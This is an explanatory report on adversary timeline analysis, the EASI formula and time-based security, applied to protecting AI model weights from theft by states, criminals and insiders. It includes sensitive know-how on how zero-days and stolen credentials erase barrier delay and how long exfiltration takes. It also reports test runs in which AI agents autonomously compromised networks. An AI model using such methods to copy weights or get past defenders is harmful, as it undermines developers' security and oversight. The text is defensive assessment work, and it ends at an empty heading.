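# Adversary timeline analysis when exploits, stolen credentials or insiders remove a barrier's delay

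## How adversary timeline analysis works

Adversary timeline analysis is a method for judging whether a protected site can stop an intruder before the intruder finishes the job. The assessor picks a route to the target and estimates how long each obstacle on it would delay an attacker. The assessor then compares the time the attacker would still need after an alarm goes off with the time the defenders need to arrive. The site passes on that route if the attacker needs longer. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, a research centre of the US Department of Energy, developed the method in the 1970s for plants that hold nuclear material, and instructors still teach it for that purpose.

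A newer candidate for adversary timeline analysis is the computer network that stores an advanced AI model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. A copy of the weights is enough to run the model. The policy research organization RAND (2024) noted that training GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading models, reportedly cost $78 million, while running a model of that kind cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). A thief avoids the training cost, as well as any restrictions and monitoring the developer applies to its own users.

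RAND paid particular attention to foreign states. It interviewed 32 experts, then sorted attackers into five classes by resources and defined a security level (SL) to counter each class. A network at SL1 can likely stop amateurs, and one at SL2 can likely stop most professional attackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort. SL3 covers the big criminal groups and disgruntled employees. SL4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups, and SL5 should stop most of the few operations that the most capable states give top priority. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 could not yet be achieved.

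Each level comes with a long list of measures, including two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. But eight layers that an attacker clears in a minute each give defenders less time than two layers that take an hour each. An assessor of such a network therefore has to estimate how long the remaining layers will delay the attacker after an alarm, and whether that is longer than the defenders need to respond. Some attackers already have a way past one of the layers, which complicates the assessment.

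A barrier is anything an attacker has to get past to reach the target, such as a fence, a locked door, a login page or a firewall between two networks. Its delay is the time the attacker spends getting past it during the attack, when someone could notice. For detection, the Sandia study *Comparison of Two Methods to Quantify Cyber and Physical Security Effectiveness* (Gordon and Wyss, 2005) requires that the sensor works, that its signal reaches the alarm station, and that the security staff assess the alarm. The detection probability of a step is the chance that all three happen, so an alarm that a guard ignores counts as a failure to detect.

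Response time runs from the alarm until defenders stop the attack. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Vulnerability to Intrusion System Analysis (VISA) Methodology*, a training module for nuclear sites, includes in this the time an operator takes to assess the alarm and notify the head of shift, and the time a team then takes to put on its gear and reach the building. On a network, the equivalent would be the time an analyst takes to read the alert, find someone with the authority to cut the connection, and get it cut.

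Some attackers can get past a barrier with almost no delay and without breaking it. They may exploit a zero-day, a software flaw that its maker doesn't know about or hasn't yet fixed. They may use a credential, which is a password, key, token or login session that a system accepts as proof of identity. They may also have help from an insider, a person with authorized access who attacks or assists an attacker, willingly or under pressure. RAND advised defenders at SL3 and above to assume that attackers have some unexpected access or capability.

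### From simulation to pocket calculator

According to its own published history, Sandia National Laboratories moved into physical safeguards and security training under new management after the attack on the 1972 Munich Olympics, and the work became a permanent line of business over the following decade. By 1974 a group there was building mathematical models of security at nuclear sites, sponsored mainly by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

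*Safeguards Methodology Development History* (Chapman, Bennett and colleagues, 1979) describes two of the first programs, one for outsiders who force their way in and one for insiders. Both were Monte Carlo simulations, which run the same attack many times with random variation and record how the defenders fare. Some critics wanted more realistic tactics. Others objected that simulating one attack on one route reveals little about the site as a whole, and the programs ran too slowly to try every route.

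EASI, the Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, is one of the quicker methods that followed, and it replaces the simulation with a formula. Harold Bennett of Sandia published it in January 1977, and that year's user's guide gave worked examples for a programmable pocket calculator. In *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators*, Bennett and Sasser (1978) released versions that stored the inputs, so a user could change one number and repeat the calculation without re-entering the rest. The TI-59 version could handle a route of up to 25 tasks and 25 sensors. Bennett and Sasser recommended changing the response time or one detection probability to see how much the result changes.

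EASI later moved to the IBM personal computer as Sandia National Laboratories' *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model*, and by 2005 Gordon and Wyss were running it in an Excel spreadsheet. The formula changed little over that time.

### The test and the critical detection point

In its simplest form the test is one inequality:

remaining delay > response time

The timeline total is the sum of the delays an attacker still faces after a given point on the route. Delay before the first alarm does not help the defenders, however solid the barrier. Under the US military handbook *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, a building's total delay is the time to break through each barrier plus the time to move between them, counted from the first point where a sensor detects the intruder. *PPS Design* (2025), a set of National Nuclear Security Administration workshop slides on protecting research reactors, still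 lists "delay after detection" among its principles for barriers.

The delay remaining on a path shrinks with every step the attacker takes. The critical detection point is the last point where an alarm still leaves more delay than the response needs. To find it, the assessor adds up the delays backwards from the end of the attack. Oak Ridge National Laboratory gives an example with a response time of 100 seconds. A thief inside a building has to defeat the tie-downs on the target (60 seconds), leave through an emergency exit (10), cross to the fence (30) and get over it (10). Counted from the end, the running totals are 10, 40, 50 and 110 seconds. Only the last exceeds 100, so the alarm must come by the time the thief starts on the tie-downs. An alarm at the emergency exit comes about a minute too late.

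Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), part of an international training course, uses the timeline to calculate the probability of interruption, which is the chance that an alarm comes early enough for defenders to reach the attacker before the attack is complete. With fixed times, this equals the chance that at least one sensor up to and including the critical detection point detects the attacker. Suppose two sensors are early enough, with detection probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. Both miss with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the probability of interruption is 0.79. Sensors after the critical detection point don't increase it, even if they always detect the attacker.

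A second Oak Ridge exercise shows why delay is worth adding after the sensor. Five attackers blow open two doors to steal containers of nuclear material from a building whose guards need 140 seconds to arrive. The first dependable sensor is on the entrance door. Once the attackers are through that door, they need only 100 more seconds to finish the raid, so the guards arrive too late. The proposed changes include cameras, which let the operator confirm the alarm at once, and restraints on the containers, which delay the attackers by another 60 seconds. The attackers then need 160 seconds after the entrance door, so an alarm from the same sensor gives the guards enough time to arrive.

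### The EASI formula

Fixed times make the test overly sensitive to small differences. If the response takes 140 seconds, the test fully counts a sensor with 141 seconds of delay behind it but ignores one with 139 seconds, even though actual response times vary. EASI models each time as a bell curve with a mean and a standard deviation, which measures how widely actual times vary around the mean.

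The calculation uses two quantities for each sensor on the route, with the sensors numbered in the order the attacker meets them. The first, A, is the chance that the sensor raises an alarm and the alarm reaches the responders. It equals the detection probability times the probability of successful communication. The second, R, is the chance that the remaining delay exceeds the response time if the alarm comes at that sensor.

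To get R, the assessor adds the mean times of all the tasks still ahead, which gives the remaining delay D, and subtracts the mean response time T. The uncertainties combine through their squares: the assessor squares the standard deviation of each remaining task and of the response, adds the squares, and takes the root of the sum, S. Then

R = Φ((D − T) / S)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the remaining delay and the response have the same mean, z is 0 and R is one half. To spare the calculator an integral, Bennett and Sasser used an approximation that needs only the exponential key, e^(1.7z) / (1 + e^(1.7z)).

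The probability of interruption is then

P(I) = A₁R₁ + (1 − A₁)A₂R₂ + (1 − A₁)(1 − A₂)A₃R₃ + …

Each term is the chance that the first alarm comes at that sensor, times the chance that it comes soon enough. The factors in brackets are the chances that the earlier sensors missed the adversary. Only the first alarm counts, because the defenders set out when they hear it.

Gordon and Wyss describe a facility simple enough to analyze by hand. It has a fence, a portal (a controlled entrance) and a vault, and the attack ends when the attacker reaches the target in the vault. The fence takes 1 minute to climb, and its sensor has a 0.3 probability of detecting the attacker at the start of the climb. The portal takes 20 minutes with a detection probability of 0.7, and the vault takes 9 minutes with a detection probability of 0.5. At both, any alarm comes halfway through the task. The defenders need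 30 minutes on average to respond. Every standard deviation is 30% of its mean, the spreadsheet's default, so the response time has a standard deviation of 9 minutes. Gordon and Wyss also assume that communication never fails and that the defenders always win once they arrive. A full evaluation would multiply the result by the probability of neutralization, which is the chance that the defenders win.

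An alarm at the fence leaves 1 + 20 + 9 = 30 minutes, exactly the mean response time. The expected margin is zero, so the defenders arrive in time in half the cases, whatever the standard deviations. The fence contributes 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.150.

The first alarm comes at the portal if the fence sensor misses (0.7) and the portal sensor works (0.7), which has a probability of 0.49. Half of the portal's delay has passed by then, leaving 10 + 9 = 19 minutes, 11 fewer than the response needs. The standard deviations are 3 minutes for the remaining half of the portal's delay, 2.7 for the vault and 9 for the response, which combine to √(3² + 2.7² + 9²) = 9.86 minutes. Dividing −11 by 9.86 gives −1.12, and Φ(−1.12) is about 0.132, so the portal contributes 0.49 × 0.132, or 0.065.

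The vault raises the first alarm with probability 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.105. The adversary then needs only 4.5 more minutes, compared with a response time of 30 minutes, so the chance that responders arrive in time is about 0.003.

| First alarm at | Chance of that | Mean delay left (minutes) | Chance that it exceeds the response | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 0.300 | 30 | 0.500 | 0.150 |
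| Portal | 0.490 | 19 | 0.132 | 0.065 |
| Vault | 0.105 | 4.5 | 0.003 | under 0.001 |
| Total | 0.895 | | | 0.215 |

The sensors detect this attacker about nine times in ten, but most of the alarms come too late, so the defenders arrive in time only about one time in five.

Raising the fence sensor's detection probability from 0.3 to 0.9 increases the probability of interruption from 0.215 to about 0.46. Even a perfect fence sensor could not raise it above 0.5, because the delay behind the fence only equals the mean response time. The rule in *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A* is that total delay should in general equal the guards' response time, so a building that meets it exactly has at best an even chance of interrupting the adversary. Halving the response time to 15 minutes, with the standard deviation still at 30%, helps more than the better sensor, raising the probability of interruption to about 0.66.

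The fixed-time method gives quite different answers for the same building. With a 30-minute response, the facility has no critical detection point because its 30 minutes of delay do not exceed the response time, so the probability of interruption is zero. With an 18-minute response, the portal alarm just qualifies as the critical detection point because 19 minutes of delay remain after it, and the probability rises to 0.79. EASI gives about 0.55 for that case, because times vary so much that a one-minute margin gives little better than an even chance of responding in time. Where margins are thin, the EASI figure is safer to quote.

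In Bennett and Sasser's example, a saboteur crosses a fence and a yard, then breaks through two locked doors to reach a vital component. A television camera in the yard detects the saboteur with probability 0.3, and the sensors on the two doors do so with probability 0.97. The response takes 4 minutes on average, and an alarm reaches the responders with probability 0.9. The probability of interruption is only 0.35, because an alarm at the outer door leaves the responders 3.6 minutes and one at the inner door leaves them 6 seconds. Raising the camera's detection probability to 0.8 increases the probability of interruption to 0.75. Cutting the average response to 2 minutes instead increases it to 0.91, because the outer door's alarm then comes in time.

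EASI evaluates one route at a time, but a typical facility has hundreds, according to Sandia's course material. A thief also has to get out, so the number of complete theft routes is the square of the number of ways in. The site's rating is the lowest result for any route. Sandia National Laboratories (2015) explains this as a deliberately conservative assumption that the attacker can identify the weakest route. Gordon and Wyss could end the timeline when the attacker reached the target, because their example was something like a water valve. For model weights, the timeline has to continue until a copy, which is terabytes in size for the leading models, has left the network.

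### What the calculation takes for granted

The sum counts only the time an attacker spends on the route during the attack, when a sensor might detect them. This works for a steel door, because a burglar can buy tools and practise on a similar door at home but still has to cut through this one during the break-in. The formula leaves out preparation time, which the defender cannot see. That does no harm as long as preparation only makes a task somewhat shorter. With software, an attacker may spend months finding a flaw and seconds using it, and only the seconds belong on the timeline. Gordon and Wyss encountered this problem in their study, where they let a hacker disable parts of the same facility before the break-in began.

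Adding the delays together also assumes that the attacker defeats the barriers one after another and that each causes its own delay. Bennett and Sasser assume that the time for each task is independent of the others, and the rule for combining the standard deviations depends on this. Sandia's course material represents a site as nested areas separated by protective layers, all of which the attacker has to cross. Where a single wall separates an outer corridor from the target room, the analyst draws what the course calls a jump, a route that skips the layer in between. Networks can have jumps too. RAND's catalogue of ways to steal weights includes finding an additional, less secure copy. A password that works at three gates also breaks the assumption, because an attacker who has it avoids the delay at all three.

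The input values come mainly from tests. Sandia National Laboratories names performance testing as the source of detection probabilities, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory adds published data and professional judgment. For delay, according to Sandia's *Risk Informed Timeline Development* (2022), analysts have traditionally relied mostly on the quickest time anyone achieved in a test, which experts may then adjust for complications. Using the quickest time is cautious because it favours the attacker, but it hides how much the times vary. *Development of a Statistically Based Access Delay Timeline Methodology* (Rivera, Robinson and colleagues, 2013) proposes a statistical approach to building these timelines, and the 2022 Sandia slides describe ways to combine test data with the judgment of several experts.

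A tester can estimate how often a fence's sensors detect a climber by climbing the fence fifty times and counting the alarms. Even with such tests available, Oak Ridge National Laboratory warns its trainees that a calculated result can look more accurate than the data justify. Nobody has comparable test results for most steps of a computer network intrusion.

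## Deciding how much delay to credit to a digital barrier

An assessor has to enter a delay in minutes for every barrier on the route, even without test results. For a vault wall, a test team can time how long it takes to cut through a similar wall. A login page is harder to time because the delay depends on what the attacker did beforehand. Guessing the password may take weeks, but an attacker who stole it months earlier needs only ten seconds to log in.

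The timeline total excludes time spent stealing a password because that is preparation. Preparation only speeds up cutting through a vault wall, but it can replace nearly all the work of getting past a login page, and the attacker can do it in another country. Rivera and colleagues apply an even stricter rule to physical sites, counting task time as delay only once detection has occurred.

### A question to ask at each barrier

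For each barrier, the assessor can ask what the attacker must still do after the first action that the defenders could notice. The delay to credit is the time this remaining work takes.

Suppose a login page locks an account for an hour after five wrong passwords. An attacker who tries 500 likely passwords there needs about 100 hours, and the defenders could notice from the first wrong guess, so nearly all of that time counts as delay. The same page with the same settings delays an attacker who already has the password by only a few seconds, because the first action the defenders could notice is the login that gets the attacker past the page.

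If a thief copies an encrypted file and breaks the encryption elsewhere, the time spent breaking it adds no delay to the timeline, because that work happens after the theft, when defenders can no longer interrupt it. Strong encryption may still make the stolen file useless.

The clock should start at the attacker's first action with a realistic chance of raising an alarm that someone acts on. Probing a company's remote login from outside usually doesn't meet that test. It leaves traces in the logs, but strangers probe every internet-facing system all day and nobody responds to each attempt.

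*A Novel Model of Cyber Combat* (Spey and Rogozinski, 2024), a US Navy-funded study, simulates teams that break into each other's networks. Each team first waits out a countdown on its own ground, which represents the work of gaining access, and then a second one inside the network as it moves to its target. If the defenders detect the team inside, they can throw it out, and it has to start over with a new weapon. In an adversary timeline, only the countdown inside the network would count as delay.

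### Asking experts

The quickest way to estimate a digital barrier's delay is to ask people who know the technology. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory did this in 2013 for PACRAT, the Physical and Cyber Risk Analysis Tool. In *Cyber/Physical Security Vulnerability Assessment Integration*, MacDonald, Clements and colleagues describe adapting an existing timeline program for physical sites so that a route could run through both rooms and network zones. Every safeguard on the route has a delay and a detection probability. The simulated attacker moves stealthily until detected and then as fast as possible.

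PACRAT's table of values gives two-factor authentication (a login that needs a second proof, such as a code from a phone) a delay of 6 in speed mode and 3 in stealth mode, with a detection probability of 0.25 in both. The table has no unit, but an example elsewhere in the paper gives an office door's delay in minutes. If the table is also in minutes, a fence delays the attacker by 15 seconds, a lock with an ID reader by 45 seconds, and two-factor authentication by 3 or 6 minutes, depending on the mode.

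MacDonald and colleagues called these values notional. The table supports that description, since it gives the same four values to two-factor authentication, a firewall on a single computer, and a system that controls which devices may join the network. The model defines an attacker in speed mode as picking the fastest option available, so speed mode should never take longer than stealth mode, but in the table it takes twice as long. The two columns may have been swapped. Since the attacker switches to speed mode after an alarm, a route through all three safeguards gets 18 minutes of credit when the correct figure may be 9. MacDonald and colleagues wrote that data for cyber safeguards were not widely available, and they left the testing to future research.

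Rough delay values can still help compare layouts. One system that MacDonald and colleagues evaluated was much more secure than its operators had assumed, because its alarms and access controls were separate. A finding like that depends more on how the parts connect than on whether a login is credited with 3 minutes of delay or 6.

An expert value is harder to defend as a number of minutes to set against a response time. Physical delay data are sparse too. According to Rivera and colleagues, budgets and schedules often limit a test to six or fewer repetitions, and many tests have only one to three. But the physical expert has at least watched someone cut the wall. A network expert who says "90 minutes" has a particular attacker and level of preparation in mind, and readers can't tell which from the number alone. The assessor should therefore write down what the imagined attacker already has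 on arrival.

*Risk-Informed Access Delay Timeline Development*, by Osborn, Brooks and Thompson at Sandia, describes a more careful way to collect such judgments for physical barriers. The analyst asks several experts for a minimum, a best estimate and a maximum, then updates the result with any available test data. The analyst also decides how much weight the opinions get. For the chance that an attacker succeeds at a task, four experts might each count as half a trial, or two trials in all, so a handful of real tests would outweigh them. The procedure isn't specific to physical barriers, so an assessor could start a network estimate the same way.

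Osborn and colleagues also object to relying on the fastest test time. Engineers often show the test team a barrier's weakest points before a second round of tests, so the fastest times are probably far shorter than an ordinary attacker would manage. The objection is much weaker for a digital barrier, because an attacker who has rehearsed on a copy of the same product knows its weak points about as well as that test team does. The fastest time is therefore reasonable to use.

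Splitting a task into smaller steps can also change the total time. Rivera and colleagues give the example of blowing a hole in a wall, which an analyst can enter as one task or as six, from placing the charge to clearing the debris. If the analyst picks a cautious, short time for each entry, the six times can add up to much less than the time for the single task. The same distortion will occur if an assessor divides one login system into ten steps and another into two.

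### Timing real and simulated attacks

Other researchers have tried to measure how long a break-in takes. According to *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019), a survey, an early attempt by Leversage and Byres drew on the burglary rating of safes, which is the time someone needs to break in, to estimate a mean time to compromise for attackers at three skill levels. However, a safe's rating covers only the time spent working on the safe itself, while most studies of networks start timing much earlier.

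Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, collected data from intrusion experiments with student attackers. They proposed that an attacker passes through a learning phase, a standard attack phase and an innovative phase, and that most successful breaches happen in the standard phase. The times between breaches in that phase varied widely, following an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean.

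Putting the average breach time into the EASI formula could understate the chance of a quick breach. The experiments suggest that a pair of attackers needed about 4 hours per breach on average. If the times are exponentially distributed with that mean, 22% of breaches take less than an hour. Under a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 30% of the mean, which Gordon and Wyss used, fewer than 1% would. The average is also uncertain, because the 4 hours could be the pair's combined working time or the time each of them spent.

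At Idaho National Laboratory, McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005), in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, turned figures of this kind into a formula. It estimates how many days an attacker needs to take over a machine, given the number of known flaws on it and the attacker's skill. They start with the chance that the attacker already holds an exploit, a working method of using a flaw, that fits the machine:

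P₁ = 1 − e^(−vm/k)

Here v is the number of known flaws on the machine, m is the number of exploits the attacker has ready, and k is the number of flaws in the public database, which was 9,447 at the time. McQueen and colleagues assumed that an expert has 450 exploits. On a machine with 19 flaws, the probability that the expert already has a fitting exploit is P₁ = 0.6. An expert with a fitting exploit needs 1 day, and an expert without one needs 5.8 days to find or write it. The expected time is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5.8, or 2.9 days.

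The machine belonged to a small control system for industrial equipment, which the laboratory tested before and after a round of security improvements. The improvements cut the flaws that a scanner found across the system by 86%, from 154 to 21. On the worst machine, they cut the known flaws only from 19 to 11, which raised the expert's time from 2.9 to 3.8 days. With no known flaws, the expert would need 21 days, made up of about 15 days for a new flaw to be discovered (half the average interval between discoveries) and 5.8 days for an exploit. *Quantitative Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation Methodology for a Small SCADA Control System* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2006) also estimates that an expert needed 5.9 days for a whole route, with 1 day to explore, 2.9 to take over the machine and 2 to gain control of the equipment.

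Almost none of the 2.9 days is delay. McQueen and colleagues chose the 1 day for a ready exploit "somewhat arbitrarily", as a compromise between the student experiments and another writer's remark that preparing a serious attack takes a few days. The 5.8 days are the average gap between the announcement of a flaw and the appearance of code that exploits it, so they reflect the work of programmers around the world. The final 2 days come from the laboratory's own experience in developing similar exploits. In the model's flowchart, an attacker with an exploit recognizes a suitable flaw, studies and tunes the exploit, and runs it. Only the last step has to happen at the target. An assessor who credited this machine with 2.9 days against a response time of three hours would record an enormous safety margin, made up mostly of work the defenders had no chance to detect.

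The model also leaves out alarms and responders, and McQueen and colleagues had not validated its results. They meant it for comparing a system before and after improvements. Preparation time is reasonable to count in that comparison because a harder target may deter attackers. Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt updated the model for industrial control systems in *Estimating the Time-To-Compromise of Exploiting Industrial Control System Vulnerabilities*. They likewise recommend the measure for finding the most critical attacks and deciding where to spend money.

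An assessor can't reliably estimate a barrier's delay from the flaws found in a vulnerability scan. In *Empirical Analysis of System-Level Vulnerability Metrics through Actual Attacks*, Holm, Ekstedt and Andersson (2012) studied 34 successful attacks from an international cyber defence exercise with more than 100 participants. They used network traffic and the logs of attackers and observers to reconstruct how long each attack took, then compared the times with 18 measures built from the standard severity scores for software flaws. The scores alone did not accurately reflect the time to compromise, and measures based only on the worst flaw did less well than those that used all the flaws.

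### Timing AI agents

AI agents now act as attackers in many such tests. Their runs usually start from a foothold inside the network, so their times are a better match for delay than the Idaho figures.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network of about 20 machines in which an attack takes 32 steps. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, or an average of 38 minutes per step. In 2026 AISI found that a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The network had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alerts.

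In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an agent took full control of a larger test network in about 48 hours over five sessions, including some time the researchers spent trying out different agent set-ups. The tightest timing comes from *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026), which used a practice network of three domains, each a group of computers under one directory of accounts. The attack took 134 minutes with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 182 with the earlier Opus 4.6. Without the harness, the software that coordinates the models and their tools, the same models took three to five times as long when they got comparably far, and often ran out of time.

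Some tests of AI attackers don't produce a time that an assessor can use as a delay. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) tested ten professionals and several agents on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. The best agent came second overall, but the comparison was based on the number and quality of the flaws each participant found.

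These times can be too long because the agent has to explore a network the attacker may already know, or too short because the agent doesn't have to hide. After an alarm, however, an attacker has little reason to keep hiding, so the time measured without stealth is more relevant to the timeline total. These measurements also go out of date quickly. Moving from Opus 4.6 to 4.8 cut the attack time by 26%, so assessors should record the test date and repeat the test when better models appear.

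According to *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), the mean time to get data out in real intrusions fell from nine days in 2021 to about two in 2024, and many intruders finished in less than an hour. An assessor can learn little about the barriers from the long times, because those intruders may have been in no hurry. The short times are more useful because they set an upper limit on how long the barriers in those networks held.

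### Crediting no delay at all

The security writer Winn Schwartau would leave out the barrier times altogether. His approach, time-based security, begins with the inequality

P > D + R

where P is the time that protection holds, D the time to detect the attack and R the time to react. This is the same race as in adversary timeline analysis. Subtracting D from both sides leaves the protection time that remains after the alarm on one side and the response time on the other.

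Schwartau then sets P to zero because nobody knows how long a digital barrier will hold. New flaws appear daily, administrators misconfigure their defences or forget to switch them back on, and a test shows only how strong a network was when it was tested. He treats the barrier like a jeweller's shop window, which one hammer blow removes, so the exposure time is E = D + R. In his network example, a detection system takes 10 seconds to notice an attack, notifying someone takes 2 minutes, that person needs 5 minutes to get to a place where they can act, and fixing the problem takes 2 minutes. The exposure is 9 minutes and 10 seconds, and the owner has to ask how much damage an attacker could do in that time.

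This method lets defenders measure their own detection and reaction in drills, without guessing what an attacker knows. It also fits the attackers that worry AI developers most. McQueen and colleagues considered a similar rule, which treats every known flaw as an open door, and rejected it as too pessimistic because it ignores less capable attackers. They conceded that it has some merit if the attacker is highly skilled and determined to get into that particular site. A leading state hacking group pursuing model weights fits that description.

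With P at zero, a network with one firewall and a network with eight layers have the same exposure if their alarms and responders are equally fast, so the method can't show whether a new barrier was worth buying. It also assumes that the alarm will eventually sound. If it never does, D has no upper limit and the 9-minute figure doesn't apply.

Reaction time can also be harder to measure than Schwartau suggests. He says notification can take as long as 64 hours, the time from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday. A talk at WEIS (2017), a workshop on the economics of information security, used the 2014 hijacking of flight ET-702 as an example. The pilot who took over the plane told ground control, so detection was immediate. But the plane reached Geneva at 6:02 a.m., and the Swiss Air Force did not operate before 8 a.m. on weekdays. Quick action may also fail to end an attack. In *Dynamic Cyber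 Ranges*, a defending agent changed every password in the domain, but the attacking agent found the new administrator password in the defender's command logs. A drill that stopped the clock when the passwords changed would have understated the response time.

The model presented at WEIS kept a protection time, and an assessor of a weight store has reason to do the same, because an attacker can't do all of the work in advance. A sensible approach is to start each barrier at zero delay, then add time for the work that remains after the first noticeable action. The assessor can use the fastest measured time for that work or, if there is none, the experts' minimum estimate.

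### A network with five barriers

In an invented example, an AI developer keeps one terabyte of model weights on its internal network. Its assessor has asked experts to estimate the delay at each barrier and entered their answers unchanged. The staff need 180 minutes to respond to an alarm.

| Barrier | What the attacker has to do | Delay (minutes) | Delay left at the start of this step (minutes) |
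|---|---|---|---|
| Remote gateway | Log in from outside as an employee | 30 | 360 |
| Workstation to internal network | Get from the employee's computer to the internal systems | 60 | 330 |
| Privileged-access broker | Obtain a session from the service that grants administrator rights | 90 | 270 |
| Weight-store permission | Gain the right to read the weight files | 60 | 180 |
| Copying out | Send one terabyte out at 1.1 Gbit/s | 120 | 120 |

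The last delay is the time needed to transfer a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 1.1 billion bits per second, this takes about 7,270 seconds, or 121 minutes, which the assessor rounds to 120.

The timeline totals 360 minutes, twice the response time, so the network passes the simple test if an alarm sounds at the gateway or soon after. The critical detection point is the broker, because an alarm at the start of that step leaves 270 minutes, while one at the start of the weight-store step leaves exactly 180, which does not exceed the response time. With the 30% standard deviations from Gordon and Wyss's spreadsheet, EASI gives responders a 99% chance of arriving in time after an alarm at the gateway, 89% at the broker and 50% at the weight store.

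Schwartau's method gives a much worse result for the same network. Even if detection is instant, the exposure time is 180 minutes, long enough for the connection to carry about 1.5 terabytes. If none of the barriers slowed the attacker, they could copy all the weights with an hour to spare.

The two results differ because the experts assumed an attacker with no password, secret exploit or inside help. Copying can't begin until the attacker reaches the files, and how long it takes depends on the connection. The other 240 minutes of delay apply only if the attacker starts without those advantages.

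## When an unknown exploit removes a barrier

The experts in the five-barrier example gave the remote gateway 30 minutes because they assumed the attacker would have to log in as an employee. An attacker with a zero-day exploit for the gateway's software doesn't need to log in. The exploit sends the gateway input that its programmers never planned for, which makes the gateway run the attacker's commands. The search for the flaw took place during preparation, so the gateway's term in the sum shrinks from 30 minutes to the few seconds it takes to run the exploit. The terms for the other barriers stay in the sum unless the attacker can bypass those too.

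### What the exploit leaves standing

Exploits sometimes fail. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's yearly review of zero-days, attributed about 35% of the 2025 cases to memory corruption, where an attacker overwrites part of a program's memory. A failed attempt can crash the program, and the attacker then has to wait for it to restart. Suppose an exploit works one time in three, and each failure crashes a gateway that takes 4 minutes to restart. The attacker will fail twice on average before getting in, which adds 8 minutes of delay.

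One attacker in three gets in on the first try, and rehearsing on the same software version improves the odds. An assessor who uses the fastest time should therefore add no delay for crashes caused by failed attempts. Crashes are more useful for detection, because staff may notice a gateway that restarts twice in ten minutes. Some exploits don't give even that warning. Injection flaws, which let an attacker pass commands to a program disguised as ordinary input, often give reliable control without the complexity of memory corruption.

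An exploit gives the attacker control of one machine, often with only the rights of the flawed program. The attacker may still have to gain full control of the machine, find out what it connects to and reach the next barrier. Defenders could notice this work, so it counts as delay. The assessor has to estimate this delay again, because the experts' 60 minutes for the second barrier assumed that the attacker was starting from an employee's computer. An attacker who took over the gateway starts there instead, and the gateway may have a more direct connection to the internal systems. Passwords also pass through the gateway, so the attacker may obtain accounts that open several later barriers.

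An exploit for the gateway doesn't work on a broker that runs different software. To find out whether the software really differs, the assessor has to check what each product runs on. Charrier and colleagues examined the 2025 exploits that broke out of a web browser's sandbox, the closed-off area where the browser runs untrusted pages. All of them went through the operating system or hardware the browser was running on, and none attacked the general design of the sandbox. Two barriers with different names and makers can fail together if they run on the same operating system.

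An attacker can't buy a copy of software that a developer wrote for its own use, so they have to look for flaws in the live system, where the search counts as delay. This holds only while the code stays secret. In 2025 Google traced a campaign to espionage operators linked to China who targeted technology companies' intellectual property, potentially including source code. Charrier and colleagues warned that thieves could use such material to find new flaws in the companies' products. The search would then happen before the attack and no longer count as delay.

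### How many exploits attackers have

Defenders can't inspect an attacker's stock of exploits, but *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study, analysed a similar collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. The exploits and their underlying flaws survived for an average of 6.9 years after initial discovery. About a quarter lasted no more than 1.5 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. In a given stockpile, outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws within a year. Exploit developers took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit after finding an exploitable flaw.

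A group that adds ten exploits a year and keeps each for 6.9 years would eventually hold a stock of about 69. Going by the 22 days, an exploit costs roughly a few weeks of a specialist's pay plus the cost of finding the flaw, which any state could afford.

Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* called the study's dataset small and potentially idiosyncratic. It also pointed out that the study measured how often flaws become public, whereas the more worrying question is how often a rival government secretly finds the same flaw. An assessor can't tell from the size of one group's stock of exploits whether a particular attacker can open a particular gateway.

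Google's more recent figures count exploits that attackers actually used, with 90 zero-days in 2025, 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Security and networking products, which act as barriers, accounted for 21 of the 90 in 2025. Just over half of the zero-day use that Google attributed to state espionage groups targeted these products and other edge devices, which sit at the boundary between a network and the internet. An assessor should therefore trust the outermost barrier's delay least.

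Attackers can buy exploits instead of finding the flaws themselves. For the first time, Google attributed more zero-days to commercial surveillance vendors, which sell hacking tools to governments, than to traditional state espionage groups. The total of 90 is a minimum because it covers only cases that someone detected and disclosed. It leaves out exploits kept in reserve, and most edge devices can't run the software that would reveal an intrusion.

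*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that exploits were the way in for 32% of the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, investigated in 2025. The mean time to exploit a flaw fell to "an estimated -7 days", counted from the day the maker releases a fix, so on average attackers struck about a week before a fix was available. In 2018, the mean was 63 days after the fix, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

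The mean can be minus seven days even if most of the flaws were exploited after a fix was out, and so were not zero-days. For example, three flaws exploited 2, 5 and 10 days after the fix and a fourth exploited 45 days before it have a mean of minus seven. Like the 5.8 days in the Idaho model, the figure measures events outside the attacked network and does not belong in a timeline total. But it weakens one common reason for crediting a barrier with delay, that the site installs every fix on the day it comes out.

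### What AI has changed

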